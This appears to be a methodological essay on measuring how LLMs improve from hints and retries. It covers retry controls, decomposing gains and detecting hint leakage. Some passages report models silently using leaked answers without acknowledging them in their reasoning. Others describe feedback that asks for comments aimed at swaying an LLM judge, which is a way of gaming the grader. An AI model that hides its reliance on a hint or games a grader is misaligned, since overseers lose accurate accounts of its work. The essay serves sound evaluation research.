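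These models are now old. A more recent experiment with small open models separates the effect of retrying from two other effects, seeing a failed program and learning why it failed. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries on each of the 378 short programming tasks that make up MBPP+. In one condition, the model received only the original task each time. In another, it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect. In a third, it saw the failed program along with a failing input, the expected output and the actual output. The scores, in per cent, were:

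| Model size (parameters) | First attempt | New attempts | Failed program and "incorrect" | Failed program and test output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 |

Test output appears to raise the smallest model's score by 12.2 points compared with its first attempt, but it lowers the score by 6.1 points compared with new attempts. The test output made no significant difference compared with the bare notice at any model size.

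Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, meaning that a model stays too close to its failed program. When the models saw that program, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when they started again from the task alone. In a fourth condition, the models were asked to explain the failure before rewriting. This made near-copies less common but never scored significantly better than starting again, and it used at least 2.5 times as many tokens.

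Anchoring mattered less for models with better first attempts. Across two families of models, the loss from seeing the failed program fell from 13.8 points for a model that scored 20.1% on its first attempt to 1.9 points for one that scored 70.9%. The much stronger models of late 2026 may therefore lose little from anchoring, at least on tasks this short.

In Verma's experiment, the models returned exactly the same program every time they received the same task at temperature 0. A retry control at that setting would show no improvement, so the whole gain would wrongly seem to come from the feedback. Verma therefore ran all the retries at temperature 0.8.

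### Splitting the gain on PAIR-Bench

PAIR-Bench includes a retry control for two of its eight models. In this run, the models could revise their programs for the same number of turns as in the main experiment but received no hints at any depth. The percentages in *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* give the following split:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
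|---|---|---|
| First-attempt score | 53.18% | 35.90% |
| Score after retries without hints | 78.63% | 57.72% |
| Score after retries with hints | 95.45% | 90.90% |
| Gain from retrying | 25.45 points | 21.82 points |
| Further gain with hints | 16.82 points | 33.18 points |
| Further gain as a share of what retrying left unsolved | 78.7% | 78.5% |

The last three rows are calculated from aggregate figures. The paper describes the run without hints as a sanity check and concludes that the improvements are not merely due to repeated prompting. That is correct for both models, but retrying alone accounts for 60% of Gemini's gain and 40% of Qwen's.

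The retry control also changes the comparison between the two models. Qwen's total gain is 12.73 points larger than Gemini's, but Gemini has the higher repair rate, at 90.3% to 85.8%. Without hints, Gemini repaired 54% of its failures and Qwen repaired 34%. For each model, hints closed about 79% of the remaining gap to 100%. By this measure, the hints helped both models about equally, and Gemini's higher repair rate comes from its retries.

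Aggregate figures don't show which programs Gemini repaired in each run. It solved 346 of the 440 programs without hints and 420 with them, a difference of 74. But with hints it may have repaired more than 74 of the 94 programs that retrying left unsolved, if some programs it repaired by retrying stayed faulty in the run with hints. The share of those 94 repaired with hints is therefore between 79% and 100%. Results for each program would give the exact share and allow a McNemar test between the two runs.

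Subtracting the retry-only score also counts every repair the model could eventually have made without a hint as a gain from retrying. If Gemini needed nine turns to find a fault by itself and one turn with a hint, the hint added nothing to the final score but saved eight turns. Evaluators who care about speed could compare the scores after each turn.

In the run without hints, the models revised an existing program, and anchoring on that program may have lowered their scores. They might have scored higher by starting again from the task alone, in which case less of the gain would be due to the hints.

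### Ten tries with and without a teacher

A comparison with more models and tasks gives a similar picture. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, tested thirteen open models from 1 to 120 billion parameters, each both as a student that solves problems and as a teacher that comments on wrong answers. The students had up to ten attempts at each problem. In the control condition, they could see their earlier attempts but received no feedback. The gains, averaged over students, were:

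| Task set | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with the best teacher (points) | First as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 20.7 | 36.9 | 56% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 17.8 | 35.1 | 51% |
| BBEH Linguini (working out language rules) | 7.6 | 17.6 | 43% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual patterns) | 11.6 | 23.1 | 50% |

Retrying accounts for roughly half of the gain even with the best teacher. The students' own feedback added at most 6 points to the gain from retrying. The teachers' contribution is probably a little smaller than it appears in the table, because Cupiał and colleagues chose the best teacher for each student after seeing the results, and the best of many noisy results tends to be partly due to luck.

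The figures for ARC-AGI-1 also show why both runs should begin from the same saved first attempts. Subtracting the gains from the final scores gives an average first-attempt score of 6.6% in the run without feedback and 10.1% in the run with the best teachers. No student had received any feedback at that point, so the difference must have another cause, such as chance.

Gains with feedback may measure something that gains from retrying don't. *Seq@K* (2026) compares five successive attempts, with feedback after each failure, to five independent attempts. Models with high final scores under one procedure tend to have high final scores under the other, but a model's gain after the first attempt under one procedure does not predict its gain under the other. Using feedback may be a separate ability from succeeding by repetition, or the gains may be too noisy to correlate, which is a common problem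 with differences between scores.

### Why one retry added only 2.45 points

The retry gains on PAIR-Bench are about ten times as large as the retry gain that *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) reports for eight small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions in mathematics, logic and sport. When a model got a question wrong, it saw the right answer, wrote itself a hint that was not supposed to reveal that answer, and tried again with the hint attached. Scores rose by 4.4 points on average. In the retry control, the model received a statement that its previous answer was incorrect instead of the hint, and scores rose by 2.45 points on average.

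Much of the difference from PAIR-Bench could come from the number of tries. The small models had one retry, while Gemini and Qwen had up to ten. If every retry had the same chance of repairing any failed program, that chance would be about 7.5% for Gemini and 4% for Qwen, based on their results after ten retries. One retry would then have added only 3.5 points for Gemini and 2.6 for Qwen. But early retries usually add more than later ones, and in Verma's experiment about half of the possible gain came from the first two retries. A single retry on PAIR-Bench would probably have added more than this estimate, but much less than 25 points.

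In its retry control, *More Yap Less Meaning* told the models to return only the final answer, whereas the models given hints could reason step by step again. This probably weakened the retries, so the 2-point difference between hints and retries may partly reflect the chance to reason again rather than the hints themselves.

The average gain is small, but it also varies by type of question. On school mathematics problems, where the answer is a number, retrying added about 1 point. On questions about whether a statement about sport was plausible, it added an average of 4.8 points, and 11.0 for one model. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan point out that if one answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong, the other must be right.

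A model that made full use of this would have reached 100% on the sports questions, but the actual gains were far smaller. One possible reason is that the models were not given their earlier answers. The formula for the second attempt includes only the instructions, the question and the hint as input. If the retry control used the same format, its prompt would have indicated that the previous answer was wrong without showing which answer to rule out.

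### Four conditions that separate the parts of a gain

A single retry control gives one number for everything except the hint. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, use a more detailed design to study a related situation, in which one model writes a draft and another revises it. There is no corrective hint, and the second model reviews every draft, right or wrong. They measure four scores:

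- *x*₁ is the score of the first model's drafts.
- *x*₂ is the score after the second model revises those drafts.
- *x*₃ is the second model's score when it answers the questions directly, without a draft.
- *x*₄ is the second model's score when it gets the same instructions as for *x*₂ but an empty draft.

For a programming task, the empty draft is a valid program that does nothing. For a multiple-choice question, it consists of two meaningless reasons and an arbitrary letter. The total gain, the difference between *x*₂ and *x*₁, is then the sum of three effects:

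$$\text{Gain}=(x_3-x_1)+(x_4-x_3)+(x_2-x_4)$$

The gain from having a second model review a draft has three parts. The first comes from the second model solving the task itself. The second, which Ning and colleagues call the scaffold effect, comes from being asked to review something and from the draft's form. The third comes from the draft's content.

They tested two pairs of models. In pair 1, GPT-5-mini revised drafts by Gemini Flash Lite. In pair 2, Gemini Flash revised drafts by GPT-4o-mini. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and the LiveCodeBench set contains 1,054 programming problems:

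| | GPQA, pair 1 | GPQA, pair 2 | LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | LiveCodeBench, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁: first model's draft (%) | 61.6 | 33.3 | 50.6 | 28.5 |
| *x*₂: revision of the draft (%) | 79.3 | 87.4 | 83.9 | 78.1 |
| *x*₃: second model alone (%) | 76.3 | 89.9 | 61.1 | 43.1 |
| *x*₄: revision of an empty draft (%) | 74.7 | 90.4 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| Content effect (points) | +4.5 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −7.9 |
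| Scaffold effect (points) | −1.5 | +0.5 | +25.9 | +42.9 |
| Re-solving effect (points) | +14.6 | +56.6 | +10.5 | +14.6 |

On the science questions, nearly all of the improvement came from giving the question to a stronger model. The content of the drafts made no significant difference. In pair 2, revision raised the score by 54 points, but Gemini Flash scored slightly higher when it answered without the draft.

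On the programming problems, the largest effect came from asking the second model to improve an empty program. Ning and colleagues suggest that even an empty program leads the model to write a complete one that reads its input and prints its output properly. The way an evaluator asks for a program can change the score by more than 40 points. If the request for a revision is worded differently from the original request, part of the gain may come from the new wording.

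Drafts did help when the stronger model wrote them. With the roles in pair 2 reversed, the content of Gemini Flash's drafts raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the science questions by 26.8 points. But GPT-4o-mini's revisions scored only 57.6%, far below the 89.9% that the drafts had scored before it revised them.

### Adapting the design to one model and a hint

To apply this design to hints, the evaluator keeps the same model throughout and starts every condition from the same saved first attempts:

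| Score | What the model receives when it tries again |
|---|---|
| *y*₁ | Nothing, because this is the first-attempt score |
| *y*₂ | The original task only |
| *y*₃ | The task, its first attempt and a neutral message such as "This is incorrect" |
| *y*₄ | The task, its first attempt and the hint |

The gain then has three parts:

$$y_4-y_1=(y_4-y_3)+(y_3-y_2)+(y_2-y_1)$$

The gain in score after a hint combines what the information in the hint adds, the effect of seeing the failed attempt and knowing that it was wrong, and the gain from trying again.

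Verma's experiment is close to this design, but the model sees test output instead of a hint. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.8% to 73.5%, a gain of 13.7 points. Trying again added 18.0 points, and seeing the failed program lowered the score by 6.9. Seeing the test output added 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

In the original design, the re-solving effect could raise the score even with a single try at every question, because the second model was usually stronger than the first. When the same model tries every task again, however, the expected value of *y*₂ − *y*₁ is zero. It becomes positive if the evaluator keeps the successes and repeats only the failures, so all conditions need the same rule about which tasks to repeat and the same number of tries.

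The neutral message should match the hint, including the wording of the request to revise, but omit the information about the fault. If the hint implies that the answer is wrong, the neutral message should too. Otherwise, on multiple-choice questions, the hint's measured effect will include the gain from ruling out an option.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model uses the information in a hint should compare *y*₄ with *y*₃, but one who wants to know whether hints are worth giving at all should compare *y*₄ with the better of *y*₂ and *y*₃. For Verma's 3-billion-parameter model, the test output may have helped a little, but the user would have done 4.3 points better by deleting the failed program and asking again.

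Models given the same number of tries may still use different amounts of computation. *DeFAb* (2026), a paper on scientific explanations that later evidence can overturn, proposes an experiment in which two groups each get one revision, one with feedback and one without, under otherwise identical conditions. The experiment would also record the tokens and time each group uses, because a model that receives feedback may write much more before it answers. If it does, some of its advantage could come from the extra computation. The evaluator can check this by giving the group without feedback more tries, so that both groups use the same total computation.

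## When the hint gives away the answer

A retry control shows how much a score would rise without hints, but not how much of the repair the hints left to the model. Suppose the hint for the summing function is "Write `sum(range(1, n + 1))`". The gain is 80 points, the same as after "Your range ends one number too early", but now the model only has to copy a line.

Leakage is information in a hint that gives the model part of the answer, or part of what the grader looks for, so that the model doesn't need to refine its output. Every useful hint gives the model some information, so an evaluator has to work out what the hint supplied and what it left for the model to do.

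### Kinds of leakage

| What the hint supplies | Example | What is left for the model |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer, or part of it | "The city begins with P" | Completing the answer |
| A fact that the task left out | The exact name of a dataset | Using the fact in the right place |
| The repair | The corrected line of code | Copying it without breaking anything else |
| What the grader checks | "Add a comment that mentions requirement 2" | Satisfying the check, whether or not the work improves |

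When a question has a short answer, the main risk is that the hint reveals it. On a multiple-choice question, even telling the model that its answer is wrong rules out an option. A short hint is less likely to give away a whole program, so for programs the bigger concern is that the hint supplies missing facts, a finished repair or the grader's criteria. The checklist hints in RefineBench openly reveal what the grader checks.

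### Leaks in the interviewer test

Rontogiannis and colleagues instructed their interviewer not to solve the task for the model too early. But they also instructed it to supply the code for downloading the dataset and to quote the reference solution after repeated mistakes, so it inevitably gives away some of the answer.

The paper's appendix gives 15 examples of the interviewer's messages. One confirms that a program is finished, and the other 14 ask for changes. Several supply facts that the model lacked. On a spam-filtering task, o4-mini's program looked for the labels in a column named "Category". The interviewer gave the correct name, "Spam/Ham", and explained how to turn the labels into ones and zeros. On a task about product reviews, the interviewer gave o3-mini the name of the function to call, the full name of the dataset and the name of the part to load.

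A programmer could find the column's name in seconds by opening the file. The model under test receives the interviewer's hints but not its program's output, so it had no way to look up the name. The hint therefore made up for this missing tool as much as for a lack of skill.

Other messages contain the repair. On the product-review task, the interviewer recommended replacing o3-mini's training method with the one in the reference solution, and named the library function that implements it. In another interview, GPT-3.5 Turbo had left out a short script that starts a web application. In the seventh round, the interviewer sent the complete script and told the model to copy it exactly.

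The interviewer also had to ask for comments linking the code to the requirements, and 12 of the 14 messages include this request. In one, the interviewer tells o4-mini that the comments are necessary for "clarity and grading". A comment that repeats the requirement's wording could make the judge more likely to look in the right place, and a comment claiming that the code meets the requirement may persuade the judge to agree. Either way, the score can rise without any change in what the program does.

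One task, about hiding text in images, required someone to check by hand that the text was there. A hint described in the evaluation report on o3-mini's interview asked for comments that explicitly stated this step, but adding those comments would not carry out the check.

The instructions for the first attempt already ask for comments on each requirement. The hints repeat this rule, which probably makes the revised programs follow it more closely. An evaluator could remove this advantage by deleting all comments from both versions before the judge reads them.

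### Facts that a developer would also supply

A developer who knew the column's name would tell the coding agent. Withholding such facts would be unrealistic in an evaluation meant to predict how useful a model will be to someone who knows the data.

This is a good defence of the hints, but it means the gain measures how much the model didn't know and whether it could use a missing fact once it had it. A model that already knows where to find a dataset gains nothing from being told, so it can appear worse at refinement than a model that didn't know. This may have affected the interviewer test considerably, because most of the improvement was in finding data.

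An evaluator can separate the two abilities by putting the facts in the task description, so that every model has them before its first attempt. For the spam filter, the description would include the column's name and the code for downloading the data. If much of the gain then disappeared, that part must have come from the hint supplying missing facts. The remaining gain would be a better measure of repair.

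Rontogiannis and colleagues warn that "overly specific hints risk revealing solutions", while vague ones may not lead to any improvement.

### Masking the answer

The simplest precaution is to remove the final answer from the hint. Jiang and colleagues do this, but they allow the feedback to include detailed solution steps, which may leave the model little to do. Suppose the model must find the total cost of 15 tickets at 12 dollars each, plus a 6-dollar booking fee. Feedback with the steps "multiply 15 by 12, then add 6" omits the answer, 186, but leaves the model only the arithmetic.

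*Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) shows that masking the answer in a hint may not be enough to hide it. In its experiment, models received mathematics problems with a hint attributed to a professor. The hint contained either the answer or an arithmetic expression equal to it. On GSM-Hard, a set of school problems, Gemini 2 Flash scored 68.0% without a hint, 89.4% with the answer and 84.0% with an expression containing two operations. The expression produced three-quarters of the gain that the answer did, even though a search for the answer would not have found it in the expression. GPT-4o gained much less, 6.3 points from the answer and 2.3 from the expression.

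Masking is even less reliable when the answer is a word. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were given a secret word and wrote stories that were not supposed to reveal it. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase above the Atlantic to polish a great lens, and a guesser found the word in the first round. In a test with two candidate words, the correct choice rate for Opus 4.6 was 78.1%, compared with 50% by chance. A hint-giver that knows the answer may steer the model towards it in a similar way, even if it follows its instructions exactly.

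Some evaluators use another model to check hints for leaks, but the result depends on the instructions they give it. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), the judge flags a leak only if the hint states the final answer or something mathematically equivalent. That judge would flag the professor's expression. It must allow methods and partial set-ups, so it would probably allow the advice about the tickets if it classed that as a method. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) uses a judge to decide whether the hints "reveal too much information about the answer", but does not define how much is too much. Because the two judges apply different criteria, their leakage rates would not be comparable.

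Withholding the answer from the teacher, the model that gives the hint, is safer. Cupiał and colleagues did this in their main experiments because smaller models tend to leak a solution when given it. They also tried giving teachers the answer or a full solution, but this helped only for some tasks and models, so withholding it may do less harm than one would expect. A capable teacher can still solve the problem itself and reveal its own answer.

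### Searching for a telltale phrase

Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *ConvCodeWorld*, checked for leakage in feedback on 1,140 Python problems. In one version of their test, a model plays an expert programmer who compares the program under test with the correct code. The instructions refer to this as the "ground truth code" and forbid the expert to leak it or reveal that it has access to it. Han and colleagues counted a message as a leak if it mentioned the ground truth code. They also measured how much each expert's feedback helped three models after one round:

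| Model playing the expert | Messages that mention the ground truth code (%) | GPT-4's score (%) | GPT-4 Turbo's score (%) | GPT-4o's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | – | 46.0 | 48.0 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4 | 51.1 | 65.1 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.4 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 67.1 | 65.4 | 64.2 |

GPT-4o almost never mentioned the ground truth code it had been shown, so Han and colleagues chose it to write the feedback in their main experiments. But checking for such mentions doesn't measure how much of the correct code the feedback gives away. Their example of acceptable feedback points out that the model called a function for creating archives incorrectly, then gives the correct call with all its arguments. It passes the check because it doesn't mention the ground truth code.

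The check can also flag a message that reveals little. Han and colleagues give the example of feedback that the program, unlike the ground truth code, doesn't handle division by zero. Without the reference to the ground truth code, this would be an ordinary and useful hint.

GPT-4o's feedback helped all three models most, although it had by far the lowest leakage rate. Perhaps GPT-4o explains faults better, or perhaps it gives away as much code as the others without mentioning where it came from. The phrase count can't distinguish these explanations.

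The same check would find a lot in the interviewer test, where nine of the 14 printed messages that ask for changes mention the reference solution. The printed messages are selected examples, so the proportion may differ in the full set. Mentioning the reference solution also tells the model that the advice is reliable, which the model would otherwise have to judge.

### Comparing a hint with the full solution

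Han and colleagues also gave the models the correct code itself. GPT-4's score rose from 46.0% to 70.0% with the expert's feedback and to 97.9% with the correct code. GPT-4o's score rose from 50.8% to 68.5% with feedback and to 79.7% with the code. The scores with feedback are a few points higher here than in the table, although the set-up appears to be the same. Because the correct code helped much more than the feedback, Han and colleagues conclude that the feedback was unlikely to be a direct copy of the code.

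The comparison rules out complete copies of the correct code in most messages, but not partial leakage. The feedback produced 46% of the gain that GPT-4 got from the correct code, and 61% of the gain that GPT-4o got. The average gain would be the same if every message revealed about half of what the model needed, or if half the messages revealed everything and the rest were useless. Reading the messages alongside the results for individual problems could help distinguish these cases.

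GPT-4o still failed a fifth of the problems when given the correct code, so a post-hint score well below 100% is not evidence that the hints were free of leaks.

### Searching for the answer itself

In *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback*, Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) had one model play a student solving school mathematics problems in 11 languages. When the student's answer was wrong, a tutor model that knew the correct answer wrote a hint. The researchers told the tutor not to reveal the answer, and used a program to check whether it appeared in the hint as a separate number.

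The highest leakage rate for any combination of student, language group and type of hint was about 8% with Llama 3.1 8B as the tutor and about 2% with the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Tonga and colleagues conclude that leakage is unlikely to affect their main results much, since those use the larger tutor.

These rates understate how often a hint contained the answer. Tonga and colleagues divided the number of leaking hints by the number of problems, but the tutor wrote hints only for problems the student got wrong. If a student solved half the problems unaided, a reported rate of 2% would mean that 4% of the hints contained the answer. Leakage appeared to be higher in the four languages with less training data, and Tonga and colleagues suggest that the tutors found these languages harder. Part of the difference could also come from students making more mistakes in those languages and so receiving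 more hints.

The search can flag harmless hints and miss real leaks. If the answer is 3, a hint that mentions "3 children" counts as a leak even if it doesn't reveal the answer. The search misses a hint that writes the answer as a word, or one that tells the student to double 9 when the answer is 18.

Tonga and colleagues also looked at just the hints that helped a student reach the right answer. For most languages, almost none contained the answer, though in Thai and Swahili more than 2% did. This rate is more informative than the overall rate because a leak can inflate the gain only if the student's revised answer is right.

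Once evaluators have found the leaks, they can check how much the results depend on them. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) does this in a related test of how well one model can use part of another's reasoning. It removes credit wherever a detector finds that the reasoning has already revealed the answer. This moved six of the twelve models by three or more places in the ranking on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but changed the order much less on sets of mathematics and law-school admission questions.

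Withdrawing credit for repairs that followed a leaked answer gives a cautious estimate of the gain, because the model might have made some of those repairs without the leak. Leaving out the affected tasks altogether can make a model look better than it is. In the interviewer test, for example, the tasks with the worst leaks are probably among the hardest for that model.

### What a single token can do

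Giving a model even a very small part of an answer can have a large effect. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this on factual questions by placing the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. They liken this to people who can't quite recall a word until they hear its first sound. They tested 16 openly available models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. Their main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, so the cue is never the whole answer.

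The first token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on the English questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had a repair rate of 46.3% and a harm rate of 5.5%. A random token in the same place lowered accuracy for every model, by 22.7 points on average. On Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, while a generic opening phrase made no difference. The token's content therefore mattered, not just that Sok and colleagues had started the reply for the model.

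These results could mean that the models had learned the answers but had trouble starting them. The token also gives information about the answer, however. Sok and colleagues point out that someone who is told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without having known the answer.

To help separate these explanations, they had the models reason about each question 16 times without a cue. At least one of the 16 answers was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 59% of all its errors. The model could therefore often reach the same answers without the cue. However, some of these right answers may have been lucky guesses, and picking the right one out of 16 requires already knowing the answer.

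They also devised a crossed-cue control, which pairs questions that have the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities. They tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They matched the pairs so that the model gave the two openings about equal probability, and used only questions for which it had given the correct opening little probability. If the token only supplied information, the model should continue with equal confidence from either one.

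Each of the four models in this test was more confident after the correct token than after the wrong one on 60% to 67% of the questions, where chance would give 50%. This is good evidence that the models had some relevant knowledge, but it was often not enough for them to reject a wrong token. Llama 3.1 8B changed its original answer on 74% of the questions after the correct token and on 78% after the wrong one.

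Even if a large gain after a partial answer reflects real knowledge, it may not be refinement. The models in this experiment did not see their earlier answers, so they had no errors to find or repair. A mask that removes only complete answers from hints would miss a hint that reveals a single token of the answer.

### Why the model's explanation is not enough

A model often explains its revised answer step by step, and it might seem that an evaluator could detect a leak by checking whether the explanation mentions the hint. Marioriyad and colleagues found that this is unreliable. They told models the correct answer and checked, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, whether their reasoning acknowledged the hint. GPT-4o's results on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, were:

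| Hint | Accuracy (%) | Responses that acknowledge the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | – |
| The answer, attributed to a professor | 47.9 | 4.2 |
| The answer, labelled as restricted data | 70.8 | 3.1 |
| An expression with two operations, attributed to a professor | 25.5 | 14.3 |

With the restricted data, GPT-4o solved about 50 more of the roughly 100 problems, but only three responses acknowledged the hint. Even if all three were for newly solved problems, the model must have used the answer in most of the others without saying so. The judge may have missed a few acknowledgements, but it would have to miss dozens to change this conclusion.

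Models acknowledged hints more often when they were expressions than when they were plain answers. On the same problems, Gemini 2 Flash did so in 78% of its responses to a correct expression with two operations, and never when the professor supplied the answer itself. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that more complex hints lead models to state their reliance on them. A simpler reason may be that the model has to evaluate the expression and does so in its written reasoning. In either case, an evaluator reading the model's explanation is least likely to notice the most direct leaks.

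GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash are old models, and newer ones may acknowledge hints more often. Still, a convincing derivation after a hint does not show that the model worked out the answer itself.

### Controls for leakage

An audit detects only the kinds of leak it is designed to detect. For instance, PAIR-Bench's check on each hint can reject information reserved for a higher level, but it can't measure how much work a permitted hint leaves for the model. An evaluator can test this more directly by changing what the model receives.

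One way to test whether a hint gives away the answer is to give the model the task and the hint without its first attempt. "Your range ends one number too early" is of little use to a model that can't see the range, but "The labels are in a column named Spam/Ham" is just as useful without the old program. If a hint helps as much without the first attempt, the model didn't need to examine its own work to benefit.

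When a model is given the hint without its old program, the right baseline is a new attempt with neither. Comparing only with the ordinary post-hint score could mislead, because seeing a failed program can hold a model back, as it did in Verma's experiment. The model might then do better without its old program even if the hint leaked nothing. Advice about a suitable method would also help a new attempt, so this control shows whether a hint is about the task or about the model's particular mistake. It doesn't show whether the hint gave away too much of the answer.

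One way to check whether a hint gives away the answer is to give it to a much weaker model, along with the same task and failed attempt. If the weaker model repairs the work nearly as often as the model under test, then the repair requires little of the stronger model's ability once the hint is given.

Han and colleagues ran a test close to this control. In one version of their benchmark, every model revises the same saved programs with the same saved feedback. With programs by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and expert feedback, GPT-4 solved 89.9% of the problems within ten rounds and CodeLlama-7B solved 86.3%. The gap was much wider on their own first attempts, where they scored 46.0% and 21.8%. When the feedback came from a simulated novice who saw all the test results but not the correct code, GPT-4 solved 68.9% and CodeLlama-7B solved 53.2%.

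The expert's feedback thus removed most of the difference between a strong and a weak model. Leakage may be one reason, but three other things could also explain it: DeepSeek had already improved many of the saved programs in earlier rounds, scores near 90% leave less room for a difference, and a very clear explanation can help a weak model without giving away the repair. But a hint that makes the task easy for every model is a problem for measuring refinement, even if it contains no code.

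The weaker model must at least be able to follow the instructions and return a complete program. Otherwise it may fail for reasons unrelated to the hint, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the hint left much of the repair still to be done.

A sham hint has the same length, tone and format as the real one but lacks the useful information. For example, it could describe a fault from another task. It is closer to the real hint than a bare "This is incorrect" because it also prompts the model to look for something specific.

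The choice of sham can change the result considerably. In the experiment by Sok and colleagues, the correct first token raised accuracy by about 18 points on average, and a random token lowered it by 22.7. The gap between the two is about 41 points, more than twice the improvement over no cue. An evaluator who wants to know what the hint added should therefore use a neutral sham that doesn't lower accuracy.

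A misleading sham hint can also test whether the model checks the advice it receives. On GSM-Hard, Gemini 2 Flash's score fell from 68.0% to 44.9% when the professor's answer was wrong. If a model accepts false answers this readily, its success with true ones is weak evidence of its own reasoning.

After a successful revision, the evaluator can give the model a variant of the task that requires the same understanding but makes the leaked details useless. For the summing function, the variant could ask for the product of the numbers from 1 to n. A model that understands how Python's ranges end should get this right, while one that only copied the corrected line might repeat the mistake. For the spam filter, the variant could use another dataset whose columns have different names.

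The evaluator should also give the variant to the same model without the earlier conversation, because the model may be able to solve it without the hint. Only the difference between the two scores shows what carried over from the hint. If nothing carries over, that doesn't prove the hint gave away the answer, since some genuine repairs, such as correcting a misspelt file name, involve nothing that would help on another task. The model may also solve the variant by adapting its corrected program without understanding it. The variant should therefore change whatever the hint gave away, while leaving the original mistake just as easy to make.

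## Finding a fault versus fixing one that is pointed out

A hint reveals that the model's output has a fault, and often where the fault is, so the gain in score mostly measures how well the model fixes a fault once it is pointed out. To investigate separately whether the model could have found the fault by itself, an evaluator can give different amounts of help on the same tasks.

### Four levels of help in RefineBench

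Lee and colleagues released RefineBench in November 2025 to make this kind of comparison possible. Mathematics accounts for 32% of its 1,000 problems. The rest include essay questions from South Korean universities, law questions from the California bar exam, and problems in statistics and physics. Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no items, 9.9 on average and at most 23. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers edited it. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 items and found 96.1% appropriate.

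A model has five turns, which means a first attempt and up to four revisions. After each turn, GPT-4.1 checks the response against every item, and the response passes only if it meets them all. The conditions differ in what the model receives before it revises:

- **No feedback.** The model must either keep refining its response or declare that there is nothing left to refine.
- **The full criteria.** The model sees the whole checklist but not which items it has failed.
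- **Half of the checklist.** The feedback covers only half of the items, and the model has to work out the rest.
- **All the unmet items.** The model sees every item it has just failed, reworded as an instruction. "Does the response accurately...?" becomes "The response should accurately...".

Lee and colleagues tested 34 models without feedback and with the unmet items, but only two with the full criteria. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed, with the last three columns showing the fifth turn:

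| Model | First attempt | No feedback | Full criteria | Unmet items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | – | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

The strict pass rule makes the guided gains look larger. Claude Opus 4.1's first attempts met 64.5% of the items on average, so a typical response missed only three or four. With guidance, its score rose by 79.7 points under the pass rule but by 35.0 points when counted by items. Without feedback, its score by items rose by 0.3 points, so the two conditions still differ on this measure.

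The models may also have used little reasoning to look for their faults. When DeepSeek-R1 revised without feedback, its reasoning after the first turn was 69.7% shorter. Its answers also got worse between the second and third turns, when the share of items it met fell from 44.3% to 33.7%. The pass rate did not reflect this decline and rose by 0.1 points. Results were better in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without feedback and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

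GPT-5's result is harder to interpret. It reached 79.0% when given the unmet items, far below the 98.2% of the older o3-mini. Its first attempts met fewer items than Claude Opus 4.1's (53.4%) but passed more often (27.5%). This could happen if some of its responses hit the 10,000-token limit and scored almost nothing, in which case unfinished responses would partly explain its low guided score.

### Knowing the standard and noticing the fault

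Lee and colleagues conclude from the results with the full criteria that some models are able to refine but don't identify what to fix. The scores after a single revision suggest a slightly different explanation:

| What the model received | Gemini, one revision | Gemini, four revisions | Llama, one revision | Llama, four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full criteria | 70.7 | 75.8 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
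| Unmet items | 76.4 | 94.7 | 43.2 | 69.7 |

Gemini's pass rate rose by 41.2 points after it was shown the full checklist once. Showing it only the items it had failed added 5.7 points more. Llama did slightly better with the full checklist than with only its failed items. Once the models had the standard, pointing out which parts they had missed helped little, at least for the first revision.

Much of the difficulty of repairing an answer without feedback may come from not having seen the grading checklist. The law problems have 13.4 checklist items on average, and an answer that omits one can look complete to anyone who doesn't have the list. A careful reader could, however, find a contradiction or an arithmetic mistake without a checklist.

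An evaluator could test this explanation by giving the model the checklist before its first attempt. If Gemini then passed about 70% of the problems on that attempt, its gain with the full criteria would show that it can follow a detailed specification, but would be little evidence that it can repair its own output.

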